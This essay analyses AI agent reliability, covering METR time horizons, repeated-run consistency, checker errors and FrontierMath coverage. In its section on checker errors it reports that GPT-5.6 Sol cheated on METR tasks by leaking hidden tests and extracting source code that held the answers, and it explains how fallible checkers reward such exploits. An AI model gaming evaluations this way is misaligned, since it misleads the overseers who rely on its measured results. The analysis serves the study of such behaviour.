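The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons grew during 2025. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, may have reversed this. Its 80% horizon is almost seven times that of Opus 4.5, but we know only that its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, because METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. The ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon is therefore at least 5.2.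 If the true 50% horizon is above 33 hours, the ratio is higher than it was for Opus 4.5.

The first three rows also use an older set of tasks. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, which raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320 minutes and that of GPT-5 from 138 to 214. These estimates are very uncertain. On the old tasks, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours.

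METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 80% horizon isn't measured separately. If an agent starts to succeed on a few very long tasks while its results on short ones stay the same, the curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon then grows, and the 80% horizon can shrink. At higher success rates, the curve gives absurdly short horizons. At 99%, the horizon is about half a minute for GPT-5 and seven seconds for Opus 4.5. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

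### Tasks that agents never solve

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

If GPT-5 succeeds on the mixed tasks half the time on average, making it perfectly reliable on them would raise its success rate at this length from 50% to 67%, still short of 80%. To reach 80%, it would also have to solve some tasks that it failed in all six attempts. It may already be able to solve a few of these occasionally, since a model with a 5% success rate on a task would fail six times in a row 74% of the time. But the 80% horizon still depends on widening as well as sharpening, so a constant gap between the 50% and 80% horizons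 doesn't show that training has failed to make agents more consistent.

Growth in the 50% horizon may itself come from agents becoming more reliable within tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes". That fits the 50-step example, in which more reliable steps made a long task possible.

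METR says the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the ratio between the horizons would stay roughly constant, and agents would become reliable at tasks some time after they first succeed at them occasionally. With a fivefold gap and METR's estimate that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, agents would reach 80% on tasks of a given length about ten months after reaching 50%. The Mythos figures fit this estimate. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5's 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on the new tasks, and METR added GPT-5 to its chart nine months earlier.

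METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but this doesn't show whether the gap between the two horizons is closing.

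### Running the same task five times

Running a model on the same task several times tests reliability more directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

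One study found only small gains in agents' overall reliability across 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, so there was a large gap between pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed).

However, the overall score averages consistency, robustness to changes in the task or its tools, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency is itself the average of whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps, and uses similar amounts of computing. Getting the same result therefore accounts for only a ninth of the overall score, and an agent that solves a task by a different route each time loses points.

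Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of results as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of successful attempts. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. This can hide a large improvement. Imagine an agent that moves from the first row of the table to the second:

| Always solved | Solved half the time | Never solved | Pass@1 | Pass^5 | Consistency |
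|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 50% | 40.6% | 0.8 |
| 60 tasks | 20 tasks | 20 tasks | 70% | 60.6% | 0.8 |

The number of tasks the agent solves every time has risen by half, but its consistency score is the same because as many tasks moved from "never" to "sometimes" as from "sometimes" to "always". The score can therefore stay flat while the agent steadily becomes reliable at tasks it could sometimes do, if it also keeps starting to solve new ones. Small models can also be as consistent as large ones, or more so, as Rabanser and colleagues found, because a model that always fails a task is consistent on it.

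The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so most of the variation in the older models came from details of how the hardware processed each request. Reasoning models don't let users change the temperature, so they ran at their default settings. This may have made them look less consistent than they would have under equal conditions, but they were still generally more reliable.

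Results for the newest models are scarce. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The benchmark's questions are about real spreadsheets and reports. The model's average accuracy on a single attempt must be between 62.5%, if it got each question either always right or always wrong, and 91%, if every question was equally difficult. Without the same figure for an earlier model, we can't tell from this result whether reliability has improved.

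### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also measured how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the company's figures:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | Latest figure, November report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

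Success rates have doubled or nearly tripled in months, but agents working alone still fail on most tasks of both lengths. In September, OpenAI said that people had intervened in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Counting those runs as successes makes the agents look more reliable than they are, because a person who catches and corrects an agent's mistakes acts as a checker.

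Applied to the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives rough estimates of the gap. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, but the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, so the ratio between them doubled from 4 to 8. This result is only suggestive, because two points are too few to support a curve and the 80% figures are far below the length of the shortest task in the data.

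The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. He estimates that the 80% horizons people infer from general benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of the difference comes from the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while employees usually give agents messier work. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks are harder, the figures understate the progress.

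How high these success rates need to be depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant when a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### How checker errors limit reliability

If a checker accepts some wrong responses, a model can reach a perfect score without becoming perfectly reliable. The table shows two imaginary tasks before and after training, assuming that training multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor.

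| | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, before | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Task A, after | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Task B, before | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Task B, after | 20% | 80% | 0% |

On task A, the measured success rate rises from 99% to 100%, but the true rate stays near 91%. More training can't help, because the model gets the same reward for right and wrong responses. On task B, the model mainly learns the wrong solution, because the model found it more often at the start.

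Random errors do less harm. Suppose a checker rejects 1% of correct responses at random and the model's true success rate is 99.9%. About ten of every eleven rejected responses would then be correct. These false rejections are equally likely for all correct responses, so their effects mostly cancel out over many updates. But they add a lot of noise when real failures are already rare and each extra nine of reliability takes about ten times as much training as the last.

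Benchmarks contain many systematic errors. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated from an audit that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. If the broken tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect agent that worked honestly would score about 70%. Training on such tasks teaches a model to produce whatever the tests accept.

Other test sets have similar problems. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' overall accuracy, and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which suggests that much of the inconsistency came from the agents rather than the grading. METR removed or rewrote 55 of its 170 original tasks, mostly because the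 instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat.

Cheating is the most serious problem for measurements at the frontier. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

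| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believes Sol isn't far ahead of other leading models.

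METR didn't establish why Sol cheats so often, but notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate. Reinforcement learning could contribute, because a checker that an agent can fool rewards an exploit as much as honest work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human review to detect cheating, but any cheating they miss counts as a success. To show that an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time, researchers would have to miss cheating in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts.

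### Reliability on familiar and unfamiliar work

Outsiders rarely know which tasks a developer used for training, so they can't easily tell whether reliability carries over to new ones. Instead, they usually compare tasks that a program can check, which are the kind RLVR uses, with tasks that need human judgement.

For METR's November update, researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the quality of the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

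Tests of ordinary office work suggest the same. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for its employees. The test measured how good the work was, but not whether the models would produce the same quality each time.

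Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models and 72% of technical questions. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users, and 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. Code is easier to check automatically than most work, yet these coding tasks had some of the lowest success rates, so whether a program can check the result is a poor guide by itself to how often agents succeed. The difficulty and length of the tasks probably matter as well.

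Rabanser and colleagues came closer to a controlled test of small changes. They reworded each task's instructions in five ways without changing their meaning, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats that tools used. Most models handled the faulty tools and new formats well. Rewording the instructions had a bigger effect, which varied a lot between models, although the latest models handled it modestly better. An agent that is reliable on one wording of a request may therefore be less reliable on another, even when both require the same skills.

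The *OMEGA* results on problems that needed a new strategy showed that larger changes are harder. METR has found that time horizons have grown exponentially in several domains besides software, though their lengths differ widely between domains. That growth could come from skills that transfer or from developers adding training tasks in each domain, and the horizons alone don't show which.

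## Does this mechanism speed up or cap gains in reliability?

Reinforcement learning makes a model reliable at a task by turning occasional successes into regular ones, so the model must already succeed sometimes. People who expect fast progress mostly point to how quickly training does this, while those who expect a limit point to how few tasks models already succeed at some of the time.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that gains could come quickly. In an essay that Epoch AI quotes, he wrote that developers were "still very early on the scaling curve" for reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. On this view, once a model sometimes succeeds at a task and a program can check the result, making the model reliable takes only compute and training tasks, and better pretraining brings more tasks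 within reach. The compute can be very small if the model first learns from another model's solutions. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining.

Yue and colleagues found that training mostly doesn't change which tasks a model can sometimes solve. If so, gains in reliability are limited to tasks the base model already sometimes solves. In the toy model, each additional nine of reliability also takes more training than the one before, and much valuable work has no good way to check the results.

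Compute is another limit, as Ord also argues. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in four months. Epoch AI reasoned in 2025 that such growth could last about a year, until reinforcement learning used as much compute as the largest training runs. After that, reinforcement-learning compute could grow only as fast as the compute for those runs, about fourfold a year. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, this slowdown would cut the annual gain by four-fifths.

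### Coverage and lag

A simple model puts the two sides together. Let C(t) be the number of tasks that a developer's best model solves at least once in many attempts at time t, and let L be the lag before a model solves such a task reliably in one attempt. The number of reliable tasks is then

R(t) = C(t − L).

Suppose C grows by 20 tasks a month and the lag is 12 months. During the second year, better training gradually cuts the lag to six months.

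| Month | Solved in many attempts | Reliable, if the lag stays at 12 months | Reliable, if the lag falls to 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 540 | 300 | 300 |
| 24 | 780 | 540 | 660 |
| 36 | 1,020 | 780 | 900 |
| 48 | 1,260 | 1,020 | 1,140 |

In the second year, the model becomes reliable at 30 more tasks a month instead of 20. From the third year on, the rate returns to 20, because new tasks become solvable at that rate. Removing the remaining lag would add a one-time gain of another 120 tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated the second year's pace would predict 1,380 reliable tasks by month 48, which is more than the model could solve even unreliably by then.

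The same holds for time horizons. If the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about ten months, or a factor of five, halving the lag multiplies the 80% horizon by about 2.2 but leaves its doubling time unchanged. If the lag instead grows by one month in every four, the number of reliable tasks rises a quarter more slowly than coverage for as long as that continues.

All this assumes that coverage grows independently of reliability, which may be false. More reliable steps can make longer tasks possible, and a reliable model can produce checked solutions for training the next one. Suppose instead that C grows each month by 10% of the number of reliable tasks. In the long run, both numbers then grow by 5.3% a month with a 12-month lag, doubling every 13 months, and by 6.7% a month with a six-month lag, doubling every 10. A shorter lag therefore speeds up progress permanently in this case. The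 10% is invented, and the strength of this feedback in real laboratories is probably the most important unknown in the argument.

### A ceiling that didn't last

FrontierMath can be used to check an early estimate of coverage. Its answers are usually large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a model is very unlikely to guess one. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which are easier than Tier 4. In October 2025, the best single run by any model solved 29% of them. GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs, and each doubling of runs added less than the one before. Together, the 127 runs that Epoch AI had collected from various models solved 57%. Epoch AI extrapolated from its results and guessed that these models would stay below 70% however many times they were run.

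Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it failed every time. But 100 failures on a problem don't rule out a 1% chance of success per attempt, so GPT-5 may have been able to solve a few of the ten with more attempts.

Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on a corrected version of Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The estimate applied to the models of October 2025, so a later model could beat it without proving it wrong. The estimate also depended on the answer key. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but a review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed five, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath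 Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

If a third of the old problems were impossible to get right as marked, the highest possible score was about 67%. The 57% that the 2025 models had solved between them would then be about 85% of the remaining problems. Fable 5 scored a similar 87% in one run, so much of its score could come from reliably solving problems that earlier models had sometimes solved. That would be a large gain in reliability in about eight months. But these totals don't show whether Fable 5 solved the same problems.

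Scores on Tier 4, which has research-level problems, rose even more. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026). The report also says Epoch AI once suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6%. By then, each problem had been solved at least once by some model.

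However, Epoch AI had changed this set too. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and seven removals among the original 50 problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the old set, and The Decoder reports that it scored about 75% on the new one. The rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore consists of roughly 30 points from newer models on the old set, 40 points between GPT-5.5's two scores, and 23 points from newer models on the new set.

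Corrections can't explain all of the 40 points. On the old set, GPT-5.5 solved 17 of 48 private problems, or 35%. If it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. Chance or a different test setup probably accounts for the rest.

The old ceiling is also hard to compare with later scores because the test has changed. Epoch AI usually allowed 100,000 tokens per problem in 2025 and now allows a million, an increase that raised GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 from 25% to 29%. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the 2025 comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model did, which suggests that a tool can widen coverage without any training. Later models also had more pretraining and more reinforcement learning, and we can't separate their effects using the scores.

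Coverage is low again on harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems in mathematics and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Lean is about as strict as a checker can be, so a poor checker can't explain the low solve rate.

### How long is the lag?

The best public record comes from Tier 4, where Epoch AI tracked both the best single run and the problems any model had ever solved.

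| Model | Best single run | Solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Models at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | 6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (corrected set) | 97.6% | 100% |

The gap stayed at about six points or less, and each new record was higher than the total share ever solved as of the previous row, so the lag looks shorter than one model generation. But each model made few attempts, because the runs are expensive. With a thousand attempts per problem, the share solved at least once would probably be higher and the lag longer.

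One successful run also doesn't show that a model is reliable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, for a total of eight different problems. The two runs had only four solved problems in common, so a third of each run's successes didn't repeat in the other.

Epoch AI proposed separating reliability from new ability by measuring how much of a gain comes from problems that some model had already solved. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, up from the previous record of nine. Models had already solved 11 of the 15, so four of the six additional problems widened coverage and two came from greater reliability. Earlier models might have solved some of the four new ones with more attempts.

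Models can also use shortcuts to solve problems that no model has solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one such problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 at a cheaper setting solved 38% of Tier 4 within ten runs, the same share that the Pro version solved in one run.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, support the same conclusion as those for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra solved 88.0% in one. Even if Astra had become perfectly reliable at everything Sol solved within four attempts, at least 19 of its 32 percentage points of gain would come from tasks that Sol failed four times. But Sol may have been able to do many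 of those tasks occasionally, since four failures are only weak evidence that it couldn't. Reinforcement learning is also not the only difference between the two models, since OpenAI credits Astra's pretraining too.

### Does every nine take the same amount of work?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects agents to take a long time to become reliable. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted a "decade of agents" and said the bottleneck is "actually making it work." A reader in ctoth's forum thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* quotes his reasoning: "Every single nine is a constant amount of work." Karpathy recalls that his team at Tesla went through two or three nines of reliability in about five years.

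That is 20 to 30 months per nine, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need three to five years to reach 99.9%. In the two-part model, this is a lag and not a cap. Agents would become highly reliable at tasks years after they could first solve them, and reliable coverage would then grow at the same pace as coverage had.

The toy model is more pessimistic, since each nine takes about ten times as much training as the one before. But both claims can fit the same timeline. If the compute used on the same tasks grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase, and so a new nine, takes about 20 months. The match with Tesla is a coincidence, because engineers there also collected data and rewrote software, but it shows that progress can look steady even when each nine takes much more training, as long as compute grows exponentially. If yearly compute stopped growing after a nine that had taken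 20 months, the next one would take about six and a half years.

Karpathy's claim could also be true of the work itself if developers fix the causes of failure one at a time, starting with the most common. Suppose each cause is half as frequent as the one before. Then every three or four fixes remove about 90% of the remaining failures, so each nine takes about the same number of fixes. But if the frequency of the kth cause is proportional to 1/k², the failures left after k fixes are roughly proportional to 1/k, and each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last. Developers also have to run the system more times to find a rarer cause, unless users are already running it millions of times.

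The data on agents barely extend to the first nine, or 90% reliability. On OpenAI's internal research tasks of two to four hours, the failure rate has fallen by only about 0.15 of a nine since March 2026. Reductions can be much larger on narrower tests. OpenAI measured how often its models caused bad outcomes on computer tasks selected to provoke them. The rate was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra, a reduction of almost a full nine in one generation. With an automatic reviewer added, the rate was 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra, a reduction of less than half a nine. This is consistent with later nines being harder, but two comparisons from one company can't establish it.

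### Findings that would change the forecast

Rerunning the models of October 2025 on the corrected FrontierMath problems, with many attempts per problem, would show which ones they could already sometimes solve. If those included most of the problems Fable 5 solves in one run, the case that reinforcement learning quickly makes occasional successes reliable would be much stronger. If not, most of the gain would have come from making new problems solvable, and forecasts should be based more on pretraining and new training methods than on reinforcement-learning compute.

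Researchers need to measure the lag on agent tasks, using the same model, task list and number of attempts in each generation. If the lag halved, that would justify expecting a one-off jump. To expect a lasting acceleration, we would need evidence that reliable models widen their successors' coverage. For example, a successor trained on their checked solutions might solve more new tasks than one trained without them.

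The forecast should move towards a cap if the number of problems ever solved on a fixed, error-free set stays flat over several releases while single-run scores rise to meet it. FrontierMath Erdős could show this because Lean leaves little room for grading errors, but its small budget would have to grow before a flat total was informative. If only reliability were capped, the 50% horizon would keep doubling while the 80% horizon lagged further behind on the same tasks. For work without a good checker, the most informative result would be a rise in the share of tasks on which human judges accept all five attempts, because neither more coverage nor a shorter lag on checkable tasks guarantees such a rise.
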